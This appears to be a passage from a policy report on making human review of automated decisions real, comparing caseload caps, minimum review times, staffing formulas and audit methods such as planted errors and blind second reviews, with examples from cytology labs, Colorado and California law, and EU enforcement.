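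In March 2018, Congress raised OMHA's annual budget from about $107 million to $182 million. The office used the increase to open new branches and recruit dozens more judges. Once the new judges were at work, the backlog fell steadily, by about 117,000 appeals in the year to June 2020 and 115,000 in the year after. The effect of the money can't be separated from the effect of the judges it paid for.

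The order came seven months after Congress provided the money, and its targets closely followed HHS's forecast of what the larger office could do. Meeting those targets is therefore weak evidence that the order made anyone work faster. The order probably made it harder for HHS to let the schedule slip or move staff elsewhere, and the lawsuit may have helped persuade Congress to fund the office. No similar office received the money without an order, so the size of either effect is a guess.

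Settling appeals at 68% overpaid hospitals with bad claims and underpaid those with good ones, and no judge reviewed the claims. The judges hired after 2018 gave hospitals the individual hearings they were legally entitled to, though often several years late.

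## Guaranteeing reviewers enough time

If a lender gets 6,000 requests a month and has ten reviewers with 120 hours each for reviews, it can meet its deadline and avoid penalties for lateness by cutting each review from 30 minutes to 12. Five kinds of rule could protect the reviewers' time more directly. The table shows how a law might word each one for this lender.

| Rule | Possible wording |
|---|---|
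| Minimum review time | The organisation must allow a reviewer at least 30 minutes for each request. |
| Caseload cap | No reviewer may close more than 240 requests in a month with 120 hours of review work, and proportionately fewer in fewer hours. |
| Staffing duty | The organisation must have enough reviewers to give every expected request 30 minutes while using no more than 85% of their hours. |
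| Quota ban | The organisation may not reward or penalise a reviewer for the number of reviews completed or the share of refusals upheld. |
| Volume limit | The organisation may not issue more automated refusals in a month than its reviewers could handle at the current take-up rate. |

### The nearest provisions so far

The GDPR, the Platform Work Directive and California's new law on automated discipline at work do not set a minimum time for each review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer.

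The Platform Work Directive comes closest to a staffing duty. Article 10, in the text on EUR-Lex, requires platforms to ensure "sufficient human resources" for overseeing automated decisions and evaluating their impact. It gives no ratio of staff to workers or to decisions. Article 10 covers general oversight and also contains the protection from dismissal. Article 11, which covers reviews, does not repeat the staffing duty. A platform could therefore employ many analysts for the evaluation required at least every two years, but only two people to handle couriers' requests for review. A court might read the two articles together, but the wording does not require it to.

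National governments could close this gap, because Article 26 lets them adopt rules more favourable to platform workers. Most have yet to pass their laws, so they could still extend the staffing duty to reviews and quantify it. There is little sign that Germany will. Witzak (2026) complains in *A window of opportunity at risk* that the debate on implementing the directive has narrowed to who counts as an employee, at the expense of matters such as human review.

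California nearly adopted a similar duty in 2025. The July version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have let workers appeal against automated discipline, dismissal or deactivation. Employers would have had 14 business days to respond, and the reviewer would have needed to be someone who took no part in the decision and had "sufficient authority, discretion, and resources" to evaluate it. Time is a resource, so a worker could have argued that a reviewer with three minutes per appeal did not have enough. But legislators removed the right to appeal before passing the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the remaining bill on 13 October, calling its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

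A narrower successor, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The law requires this human involvement before the decision but still gives the employee no right to a review afterwards.

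SB 947 sets no minimum review time, caseload cap or staffing level, and its requirement to "corroborate" is weaker than the one in an earlier version of the bill. In June, the California Legislature's analysis still described an "independent investigation" by the reviewer. The final law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output, so a manager could probably comply in a couple of minutes by checking that the attendance log shows nine late arrivals. An employer may also argue that it never relied primarily on the system, and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define that phrase.

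The law makes it risky to keep no records, because once someone shows that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it either complied or did not primarily rely on the output. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a half-hour check by a manager costs $30, an employer that considered only the penalty would save money by skipping checks unless the state caught more than 6% of the omissions.

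In one narrow area, biometric identification (for example, by face), the EU AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers rather than a minimum review time. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it, according to the recital on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. A second reviewer helps if the two really work separately, but both can still rush the check.

### One hundred slides a day

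American laboratories that screen cervical smears for signs of cancer have worked under a caseload cap for decades. In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that cut-rate laboratories gave screeners an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits the story with opening the way to a federal law on laboratories the next year. Before the law, some screeners had quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

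Under the current US regulation, published in the eCFR, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and they must spread those over at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine up to 50. These limits apply to a person's total across every laboratory where they work. Each screener also has an individual limit, which the laboratory bases on their accuracy and reassesses at least every six months. The laboratory must record both slides and hours, and it may not use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target.

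Screening devices complicated the count. They save time by picking out the parts of a slide that a person should look at. Regulators approved the first one in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day, but laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count a slide that also needed a full examination. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected parts, one if the screener does only a full examination, and one and a half if the screener does both. The daily total may not exceed 100. If one slide in five needs both and the rest need only the selected parts examined, the average slide counts as 0.7 and the screener may handle 142 a day.

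A law on human review could count software-assisted cases in a similar way. When software has collected and summarised the documents, a review might count as half a case, or as one and a half if the reviewer also reads the originals in full. Reviewers who read the originals would then have fewer other cases to complete.

The weighting works only if people do look further. The American Society of Cytopathology, in advice published by the magazine CAP Today, warns that as workloads rise, full examinations tend to become rarer and detection falls. It recommends full examinations for at least 15% of machine-assisted slides, or for twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher. It also recommends no more than seven hours of screening a day and an average of no more than 70 slides, counted by the FDA's method. It considers the legal maximum too high for most screeners.

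Time per slide probably affects accuracy. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* describes research by Elsheikh and colleagues in which screeners' time per slide fell by about a quarter, from 5 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides they reported as abnormal dropped from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives nearly doubled, from 3.8% to 7.0%. Searching a slide for a few odd cells is different from reading a credit file, but in both jobs a hurried person tends to miss the unusual detail that would have changed the result.

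The effect of the legal cap itself is harder to establish. Ann Moriarty, a cytopathologist whom Paxton interviewed, considers workload limits one of the main reasons quality has risen since 1988, and much more effective than testing screeners' skills. But laboratories also began rechecking negative slides and comparing staff with one another, so no one can say how much the cap contributed. Moriarty also says the original numbers had no scientific backing.

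Laboratories have applied the regulation loosely. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the maximum as their individual limit, although the regulation requires laboratories to set each limit according to performance. He had never seen a laboratory catch its own breach. Laboratories checked that nobody had passed 100 slides but forgot to divide by the hours worked, and inspectors found the breach when they did the calculation. The laboratory usually has to rescreen every slide that the person examined that day and prove it has done so before it can pass inspection. A lender that broke a cap could likewise have to repeat the reviews, which would help the applicants more than a fine would.

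New York has had a stricter limit of 80 cervical slides a day. A laboratory's director may raise it to 96 for a screener with a good accuracy record, after notifying the state. A revision proposed in August 2026 in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) appears to raise the limit to 100 for everyone and deletes the exception. Experts who have studied this task for decades have therefore settled on different limits of 70, 80 and 100, and nobody has studied the review of refused loans nearly as closely.

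### X-ray screeners and public defenders

EU aviation security rules limit how long a screener may study X-ray images of baggage without a break, normally to about 20 minutes. This limit addresses fatigue but doesn't set a minimum time per bag, so even a rested screener can rush if the queue is long.

A break rule for people who review automated decisions would be expensive. If reviewers had to do ten minutes of other work after every 20 minutes of review, each would have 80 hours a month for reviews instead of 120, and the lender would need 38 reviewers instead of 25 for 6,000 requests. Reading files is also more varied than watching a stream of similar images, which weakens the case for copying the interval. A limit on daily hours, like the seven hours the cytology society recommends, would suit this work better.

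Washington State limits the caseloads of public defenders, lawyers for people who can't afford one. In June 2025 its Supreme Court ordered that the limit fall from 150 felony cases per lawyer a year to 47 "case credits", with more serious felonies counting for more than one credit. For the simplest felonies, that would more than triple the time a lawyer can spend on each case. Counties and cities have until 2036 to comply in full, so it will be years before anyone can measure the effect.

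The court gave them that long because lowering the cap does not increase the number of lawyers. A county that enforced the new cap at once would have had to leave some defendants waiting for representation, just as a lender that capped the caseloads of its ten reviewers would leave applicants waiting. The weighting is also worth copying. A tenant's objection with forty pages of evidence could count as three cases, and a dispute about a single cleared debt could count as one.

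### The case for and against a fixed minimum

A minimum review time can set how long reviewers must be allowed for each case or how long they must spend on it. If they must spend 30 minutes on every case, someone who finishes in ten has to leave the file open for another twenty, and that idle time counts toward the minimum just as careful reading does.

The obvious way to evade a half-hour minimum is to open several files at once, so that six files left open for the same half hour are logged as six half-hour reviews. A regulator can detect this by comparing the log with the payroll. If the lender's software records 6,000 half-hour reviews, the reviewers must have worked 3,000 hours, but ten people working 120 hours each would have worked only 1,200. If reviews may not overlap, the lender has no reason to hurry reviewers, because the next review can't start until the half hour is up. The rule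 still can't ensure that reviewers use the time to read the file.

The main objection to a fixed minimum is that some cases need less time than others. Suppose that of the 6,000 requests, 2,000 need 10 minutes each, 2,000 need 30 and 2,000 need 50. The average is half an hour, so 25 reviewers with a combined 3,000 hours could do all of them properly. If the law requires at least 30 minutes for every case, reviewers must spend an extra 667 hours on simple cases they have already finished, and the lender needs six more reviewers to cover that time. If it doesn't hire them, it can only recover the hours from the difficult cases, since no others are above the minimum. Cutting all of those to 30 minutes would fit the 3,000 hours exactly, but it would take 20 minutes from each of the cases that most need careful review.

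A fixed minimum can also become outdated. When a federal advisory committee discussed the smear limit in 2012, Roberson (2012) argued that it dated from before automated screening and did not allow for new technology. Birdsong (2012) wanted regulators to be able to change limits within a reasonable time when strong new evidence appeared. If software cuts the time needed to gather documents from fifteen minutes to five, a half-hour minimum set today may soon be ten minutes too long. If chatbots make the average objection five times longer, it might instead be too short. The number should therefore be set in a regulation with a fixed date for reassessment, not in the statute.

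Still, setting a minimum number of minutes per review has strong advantages. If the law only requires a "thorough" review, a reviewer has no definite standard to cite when a manager asks for faster work, and the manager may sincerely believe that 12 minutes is thorough. With a set minimum, the reviewer can refuse, and an inspector can use a spreadsheet to find reviews that were too short. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Counting minutes is close to the checklist end, since it is cheap but does little to show whether the reviewer would have noticed a mistake.

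A better design would probably combine an average time allowance with a threshold below which a review needs an explanation. The lender would have to allow an average of 30 minutes per request over each month, so reviewers could move time from simple cases to hard ones. Any review shorter than, say, five minutes would count as a token review unless the reviewer recorded in the file why so little time was enough, for example because the applicant disputed no facts or because the reviewer overturned the refusal at once. The five-minute threshold would need testing, because if half of all reviews fell below it, reviewers would spend too much of their time writing explanations.

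### Caseload caps

A cap of 240 requests a month per full-time reviewer allows an average of half an hour per request, so it handles a mix of easy and hard cases better than a fixed minimum time for each one. The cap has to depend on the hours spent reviewing requests, because otherwise a reviewer could close 240 in a week and spend the rest of the month approving new loans.

The easiest way for a lender to get around a cap is to register more reviewers. If ten reviewers may close only 2,400 of 6,000 requests between them, the lender can register 15 managers, who may sign 240 each, to cover the remaining 3,600. The managers might do this in spare minutes between meetings. Tying the cap to hours actually spent on reviews prohibits this, but the regulator then has to check that a manager who reported 120 hours of reviews did not also do a full month of other work.

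The lender could also reduce the number of requests that count by closing some as "incomplete" before a reviewer sees them, or by treating three objections from one person as a single case. The law should therefore require organisations to count every request they close, for whatever reason, and publish the share that never reached a reviewer. If that share rose from 2% to 30% after the cap took effect, the lender would need to explain the increase.

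Some of the laboratories' rules would transfer easily to lenders. A reviewer who works for two lenders through the same outside firm should have a single cap covering both. New reviewers should start with a lower cap, and the lender should reduce the cap for anyone whose decisions are often wrong. But the American experience suggests that employers will give nearly everyone the maximum unless an inspector asks for the evidence behind each limit.

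Employers may also treat the maximum as the expected amount, even when the law forbids it. Paxton reports a rumour from the early days of the screening devices that laboratories were telling screeners to finish 200 slides before they went home. Moriarty knew of nobody who worked this way but could see the potential for abuse. A reviewer who closes 180 requests in a difficult month could face the same pressure to reach 240.

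### Staffing duties

A minimum and a cap both limit what each reviewer does, and neither makes the lender hire anyone. A staffing duty does. "Sufficient human resources" is too vague to enforce until something has gone badly wrong, but a regulator could turn it into a formula:

*reviewers needed = requests × hours per request ÷ (hours per reviewer × highest permitted utilisation)*

For this lender, the formula gives 25 reviewers if they are busy for all 120 of their hours each month. The law should require some slack to keep waits short. Keeping 15% of the hours in reserve raises the number to 29.4, so the lender needs 30 reviewers. Together they have 3,600 hours a month, enough to handle 1,200 more requests than usual.

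The lender could dispute any number in the formula. It could forecast 4,000 requests instead of 6,000 or claim that a review takes 20 minutes, and either change would cut the requirement to 20 reviewers. The regulator could base the forecast on the last three months' requests and the review time on a sample of reviews that it timed itself. That forecast would be too low just after a new drafting tool appeared, so the duty also needs a trigger for recalculation, such as requests exceeding the forecast by 20% for a month.

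Headcount can also overstate how much time is available for review. Thirty people may have "reviewer" in their job title but spend half the week answering the sales line. Payroll records would not show this, but comparing each person's logged review time with their paid hours would.

If hiring and training take three months, a lender whose requests triple in January will be in breach of the duty until April however hard it tries. A fair rule would give it that time only if it acted at once, for example by bringing in an outside firm or moving trained staff from other departments. The duty should also start at some minimum volume. Under the formula, a landlord with a dozen flats, who may receive two requests a year, would need only a tiny fraction of one reviewer's time. The minimum could perhaps be 100 requests a month, at which a lender would already need about half of one reviewer's time.

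The serious weakness of a staffing duty is that the lender can employ thirty reviewers, enough for careful work, but still hold them to 12 minutes a case and use their remaining hours for something else. It has less reason to do this if it must pay them as reviewers anyway.

### Banning quotas

California already restricts production quotas. According to an analysis by the California Senate, an employer may not punish a worker for missing a quota that leaves no time for things such as using the toilet or following safety law. The July version of SB 7 defined a quota as a work standard that requires a set speed or number of tasks within a defined period, and under which an employee who falls short may suffer an adverse employment action. A law on reviews could use the same definition.

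That definition would miss many incentives to rush. Cigna's monthly scorecards for its doctors may not have carried any stated punishment. A leaderboard, a bonus for the fastest reviewer and a fee per completed review for an outside firm would all push people to hurry without meeting the definition. The ban should therefore cover rewards as well as penalties, and payment to contractors as well as to staff. To check compliance, an inspector would have to read bonus schemes, appraisal forms and contracts, and talk to reviewers in private.

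A reasonable objection to banning discipline for slow work is that a manager must be able to deal with someone who completes three reviews a day while colleagues complete eleven. The ban could let the manager look at the numbers and ask about them, but allow discipline only after someone has read a sample of the reviewer's files and found that the extra time served no purpose.

A quota ban costs almost nothing, but it isn't enough for the lender with 6,000 requests. Its ten reviewers can all see that 3,600 people are waiting, and many would speed up even without a target, out of sympathy for the applicants or because they want to clear the queue.

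### Tying refusals to review capacity

The last option restricts the automated system. If the organisation cannot review the refusals that people are likely to challenge, it may not issue so many of them. The limit is

*automated refusals allowed = review capacity ÷ take-up rate*

The lender makes 40,000 automated refusals a month, and 15% of those refused ask for a review. Ten reviewers with 15% slack can complete 2,040 reviews a month, so the lender could issue only 13,600 automated refusals. A person would have to decide the other 26,400 applications. At ten minutes each, that would take 4,400 hours a month, or about 37 full-time staff. Hiring 20 more reviewers would be much cheaper and would raise the limit to 40,800 refusals, enough for the whole business. The volume limit therefore gives the lender a financial reason to hire enough reviewers.

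It also gives the lender a reason to discourage requests. At a take-up rate of 5%, the original ten reviewers would be enough for 40,800 refusals, so a lender could stay within the limit without hiring anyone by making its notices vaguer and its form harder to find. A law could prevent this by assuming a take-up rate of at least 10%, even if the real rate is lower, or by using the rate of comparable lenders. Both methods are crude, because take-up varies widely between Medicare Advantage insurers under the same rules.

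Under a simpler version, the lender would have to stop issuing automated refusals once the requests waiting amounted to more than, say, 21 days of work for its reviewers, and could resume when the queue had shrunk. With 6,000 requests arriving and capacity for 2,400, the queue would reach that length after two weeks. If the limit instead applied when the oldest unanswered request was 21 days old, the lender would not have to stop until day 35, by which time many newer requests would already be certain to miss a one-month deadline.

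When a lender stops automated refusals, applicants whom the system would have refused must wait for a person to decide, and some need a quick answer so that they can try another lender. Token reviews would shorten the queue as effectively as real ones, so the rule must be combined with a protected time per case. But the rule takes effect sooner than the others, because a lender can switch off automated refusals in an afternoon, while training a reviewer takes longer.

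### The options at 6,000 requests a month

The next table compares the rules over one month. As in the earlier examples, reviewers cost £30 an hour, a full review would overturn one refusal in five, and hurried reviewers pick cases for full review at random and confirm the rest in two minutes each.

| Rule | Staff | Monthly cost | Requests answered | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline only | 10 | £36,000 | 6,000 | 429 |
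| Half-hour minimum, no hiring | 10 | £36,000 | 2,400 | 480 |
| Cap of 240 per reviewer, no hiring | 10 | £36,000 | 2,400 | Up to 480 |
| Quota ban, no hiring | 10 | £36,000 | 2,400 to 6,000 | 429 to 480 |
| Staffing duty with 15% slack | 30 | £108,000 | 6,000 | Up to 1,200 |
| Volume limit, no new reviewers | 10 reviewers and 37 decision-makers | About £168,000 | All 2,040 received | Up to 408, plus mistakes caught before refusal |

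While the team stays at ten, the choice of rule makes little difference to how many mistakes it corrects. With a half-hour minimum, the team corrects 51 more a month than with a deadline, but 3,600 more people join the queue every month. Under the minimum, those who reach a reviewer are treated properly, and nobody is falsely told that someone has examined their case. But an applicant who waits six months for a £6,000 loan has in practice lost it.

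Going from ten reviewers to thirty costs another £72,000 a month and corrects up to 771 more refusals, or about £93 per correction. That seems worth paying for a £6,000 loan but not for a £12 refund. The full team costs £2.70 for each of the 40,000 refusals. These figures leave out recruitment, training and office space, and they depend heavily on the assumption that one refusal in five is wrong. If only one in fifty were wrong, each extra correction would cost more than £900, and the money might be better spent on improving the notices or the scoring system.

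The staffing row gives "up to" 1,200 overturned refusals because thirty reviewers will reach that number only if they use the full half hour for each review. The staffing duty therefore needs an average time allowance or a cap beside it, while a cap without new staff mostly produces a queue. For an organisation of this size, the most promising combination is a staffing formula, a cap in proportion to hours, and a halt on automated refusals when the queue grows too long. The formula provides enough reviewers, the cap stops the lender from rushing reviews, and the halt limits the harm during the three months before new reviewers start work. A small organisation with a handful of requests needs none of these measures, and a regulator could reasonably ask it only to record how long each review took.

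## Checking that the reviews are real

An organisation can employ enough reviewers and meet every deadline, and still send out answers to cases that nobody considered. To check for this, an auditor has to work mostly from traces such as logs, letters and outcomes. Some of these expose bad reviews well but provide little evidence that a review was good. Tests that the auditor sets up are the most informative.

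### Time on each case

Timestamps are most useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be real. If a reviewer confirmed a refusal three minutes after opening a file with a 12,000-word objection, the reviewer did not read all of it, which would take 48 minutes at 250 words a minute. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the review was real, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

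The auditor should compare the time spent on each review with the amount of evidence. If reviewers spend four minutes on a one-line request and four minutes on one with forty pages attached, they are probably not opening the attachments. A log of which documents each reviewer opened, and whether they did so before deciding, is better evidence. Reviewers who know about the log can click through every page without reading, but doing so at least puts the evidence in front of them.

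Colorado's adopted rules treat time as evidence about the original decision, before any review. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes a rule that lets employers show that an automated score did not materially influence a hiring decision by offering evidence that the person deciding "had the time reasonably necessary" for an independent analysis. The rule sets no number of minutes, but it gives employers a reason to keep time records they might otherwise discard.

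### Override rates

Suppose 2% of the refusals that reach the lender's reviewers are wrong. Out of 1,000 refusals, a perfect reviewer would overturn 20, and a reviewer who confirms everything without looking would overturn none. Their override rates, 2% and 0%, would look almost the same on a chart, so a low rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are examining the cases.

Checking more cases helps the auditor a little. If about 2% of refusals are wrong, a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of seeing no wrong refusals in 50 cases, but less than a 1% chance in 240. An auditor would therefore have reason to question a reviewer who overturned nothing in a full month. But the auditor must already know the 2% figure, which they can't work out from the override rate.

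A normal-looking overturn rate can also mislead. A reviewer who overturned 20 of the 1,000 refusals at random would match the perfect reviewer's rate, but would correct on average less than one of the 20 mistakes.

The ICO's advice to monitor review outcomes for signs of a faulty system is sound, but an overturn rate near zero deserves as much attention as a high one. So does a sudden fall in the rate, especially in a month when requests triple.

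At the October hearing on Colorado's proposed rules, participants disagreed over whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changed the outcome, according to Legal 500. The October draft also presumed that a score had influenced an original decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw objected that the presumption would cover a trained person who reached the same answer independently, and that the rule therefore penalised accuracy.

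The objection is right about the statistics, since good reviewers will mostly agree with a good system. The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, apparently drops the matching condition and presumes influence once the decision-maker has seen the output. A decision that went against the output still counts as evidence of independence. An employer could manufacture some of that evidence by overruling the system in a few low-stakes cases.

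### Differences between reviewers

If the lender assigns cases at random, its reviewers should overturn similar shares of them. If each reviewer handles 200 cases and the typical override rate is 20%, luck alone would put most reviewers between about 14% and 26%. In a team of ten, there is still a 40% chance that at least one reviewer falls outside that range by luck. Luck is very unlikely to explain a rate of 3%, so an auditor should read some of that reviewer's files.

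The comparison doesn't show which reviewers are right. The reviewer at 3% may be careless, or may be the only one who applies the lending policy correctly. The comparison also misses the worst case, because if all ten reviewers confirm every decision, their rates are identical. And if the lender gives its difficult cases to its most experienced staff, differences in rates may come more from the cases than from the reviewers.

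### Written reasons

A quick test of written reasons is to remove the names from ten decision letters and ask somebody to match each letter to its case file. They can easily match letters that discuss the applicant's own evidence, but not letters written from a template.

Language models have made this test less reliable, because software can now write a fluent and specific letter about a case that no person has considered. The auditor should therefore check that the reviewer decided the case before the software drafted the letter. The letter must also answer the objection. If the applicant in Leeds sent a closing statement, a reply that never mentions it fails this requirement, however well written it is.

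### Blind second reviews

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides a sample of cases without knowing the first reviewer's decision or the system's score. The auditor then counts how often the two reviewers agree.

The raw count is flattering when most refusals stand. If two reviewers each uphold 98% of cases without reading any, they will agree 96% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

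*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

If the two reviewers agree in 97% of cases, kappa is only about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

To find missed errors, the auditor should take most of the sample from refusals that the first reviewer upheld. If second reviewers would overturn 20 out of 200 of these, then about 10% of all upheld refusals are doubtful, give or take roughly four percentage points. Reviewing 200 cases at half an hour each takes 100 hours, which is less than one reviewer works in a month.

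Second reviewers make mistakes too, so a third person should settle the disagreements. If both reviewers rely on the same faulty credit file, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the figures won't show the error. The sample should also include some refusals that nobody challenged.

### Planted errors

Planted errors come closest to measuring whether reviewers notice mistakes. The auditor takes a closed case with a known answer, adds an error, such as listing a cleared debt as open, writes a suitable objection and puts the case in the queue. Reviewers can know that tests happen, but not which cases are tests. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts.

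Suppose the lender's reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors. The best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but they might have caught more or fewer in a different set of 100. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% range is about two standard errors either side of the estimate, or roughly 50% to 70%. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, it would narrow to roughly 55% to 65%.

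The test is far less precise for one person. A reviewer who catches six out of ten could have a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%, so an employer should not discipline anybody based on that result.

A reviewer who overturned every refusal would catch every planted error, so the auditor must plant some correct refusals too. With both results, the override rate finally becomes informative. Let *d* be the share of wrong refusals that reviewers overturn, *f* the share of correct refusals that they overturn by mistake, and *p* the share of reviewed refusals that are wrong. The override rate *o* is then

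*o = p × d + (1 − p) × f*

and so

*p = (o − f) ÷ (d − f)*

If the team overturns 12.8% of 6,000 refusals, catches 60% of planted errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct refusals, *p* is 20%. So about 1,200 of the refusals were wrong, and the reviewers missed about 480 of them. If the true detection rate were 50%, *p* would be about 24%, and if it were 70%, *p* would be about 17%.

These figures will make reviewers look better than they are if the planted errors are obvious. Planting many errors can have the same effect, because it makes errors more common than usual and people tend to miss rare things more often than common ones. Developers in Colorado must give deployers a description of their system's known limitations and risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and an auditor could build realistic test cases around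 those. The auditor must also make sure that no test case produces a real letter or changes a real person's credit file.

### Reversals by an outside body

An outside body that can overturn a reviewed decision has no stake in defending it, but it sees only the cases that people pursue. For the same reason, the high reversal rates in Medicare Advantage can't serve as error rates. The outside body may also have new evidence or apply a different standard.

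The Digital Services Act produces some of the largest public datasets of this kind. All but the smallest online platforms must publish how many complaints they received about moderation decisions, the grounds for the complaints, the median time taken to decide them and how many decisions were reversed. They must also report the outcomes of disputes that users took to certified out-of-court bodies, and the share of rulings that the platform carried out. That share matters because the rulings do not bind platforms. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect the data in a common format, which makes comparisons easier.

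According to a European Commission count from around the start of 2026, users had challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

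The 30% reversal rate shows that complaining is often worthwhile, but not how the other 115 million or so challenges were handled. A person may have read each one, or software may have run the same check twice, and both would appear in the totals as a decision upheld. A short median time could likewise come from a well-staffed team or from almost complete automation.

The 1,800 disputes are a tiny and unusual sample of tens of millions of complaints, so the 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often platforms decide complaints wrongly. Some reversals are also made by default. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, can find for the user if the platform doesn't supply the disputed content. Such a default is good evidence that the platform failed to cooperate, but it doesn't show that the platform was wrong to remove the post. In the Centre's first report, in September 2025, more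 than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions went against the platforms, including the defaults.

The published figures would be much more useful to an auditor if platforms separated complaints decided by people from those decided mostly by software, and reported how much time people spent on complaints. Out-of-court bodies could also list defaults separately from cases where someone examined the content.

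### The records to ask for

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, since revised, listed six records that a company would have to keep for each human review.

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's identity, authority and training | Whether this person could overturn the decision, and how many cases they closed that day |
| Review timestamps | Whether the time fits the amount of evidence |
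| The primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the person sent | Whether the attachments reached the reviewer |
| The reviewer's access to the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors | Whether the reviewer could have recognised a typical fault |
| Whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output | The override rate, for the team and for each reviewer |
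| A written justification | Whether the reasons answer the objection |

These records should also include the dates of receipt and reply, which show whether the company met its deadlines. According to Staney, the adopted rules keep the 10-day and 45-day limits from the drafts.

The list has two gaps. It covers the evidence available to the reviewer, who may not have opened all of it. Each record also describes a single review, so an auditor has to compile the totals. A regulator could fix both by requiring a log of opened documents and a quarterly summary of requests, times and outcomes for each reviewer.

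Colorado's act requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In the UK, the ICO wants a record of how the human reviewed the decision, but its draft lets the organisation choose the format. This flexibility suits a firm with three reviews a year, but it will make large lenders hard to compare.

Record-keeping takes time away from reviewing. If each written justification takes five minutes, 6,000 requests take 500 hours a month, more than four reviewers' time. The lender can save most of the effort on other records by having its software log timestamps and opened documents.

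Many organisations will have no existing checks to build on. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate, though employers did measure how fast recruiters worked.

### Enforcement cases

The clearest cases so far concern organisations that offered no proper review. In June 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho used automated systems to score about 19,000 couriers and allocate their work, and couriers with low scores could lose job opportunities. The Garante found, among other violations, that the company had no measures to guarantee couriers human intervention or a way to contest these decisions. The next month it fined Deliveroo's Italian business €2.5 million after investigating similar systems.

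In October 2022 a Foodinho courier died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery, and the company's system then sent a message saying it had deactivated his account. The Garante opened a second investigation. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million over its handling of the data of more than 35,000 couriers, and again found that the company had not ensured the right to human intervention. It ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account.

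The first fine evidently did not solve the problem. It came to about €137 per courier, and the second came to about €143. Either amount would pay for about eight half-hour reviews at €35 an hour. Both fines also covered other violations, so Foodinho paid even less for failing to provide reviews.

These cases were relatively easy to prove because the Garante only had to establish that a procedure was missing. It is harder to prove that a procedure exists but involves no real review. Uber lost in Amsterdam largely because it could not show what its staff had done, and the same reasoning could work against a company that claims to review complaints but has no timestamps or notes as evidence.

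Recent penalties have also mostly concerned other parts of the process. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, then failed to explain the decisions adequately when they asked why. The Dutch authority's much larger fine against Uber, for automated suspensions of drivers, is still under appeal. Regulators seem to have taken on few cases about whether anyone read the files when a company carried out thousands of reviews.

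### Who may enforce the right

In the EU and the UK, a person whose human review was only a formality can complain to the data protection regulator free of charge, sue the organisation, or both. Under the GDPR, a non-profit body can also make the complaint for them.

The courts can award compensation, but the claimant has to prove some damage. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service that a breach of the GDPR is not enough by itself, though the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. If the applicant in Leeds had borrowed her £6,000 elsewhere at an interest rate ten percentage points higher, she might have lost up to £600 in the first year. To recover it, she would probably have to show that a proper review would have got her the loan. That is a lot to prove for £600, so the complaint to the regulator is the realistic option for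 most people.

People in the EU may also be able to get some of the evidence themselves. In another 2023 case, about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that a person's right of access covers the dates and purposes of staff consultations of their data, but not normally the names of the staff. A rejected borrower could use this right to find out whether anyone opened their file between the request for review and the reply.

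Coloradans have no comparable way to enforce the right, because individuals cannot sue a company for violating the act, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out. A tenant who receives a template reply can report it to the attorney general and hope the office pursues it. In a letter that Crenshaw quotes, the office said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. He complains that the phrase is undefined and does not bind the attorney general later. Tenants have at least as much reason to worry, since the state may never contact a landlord whose reviews are careless rather than deliberately fake.

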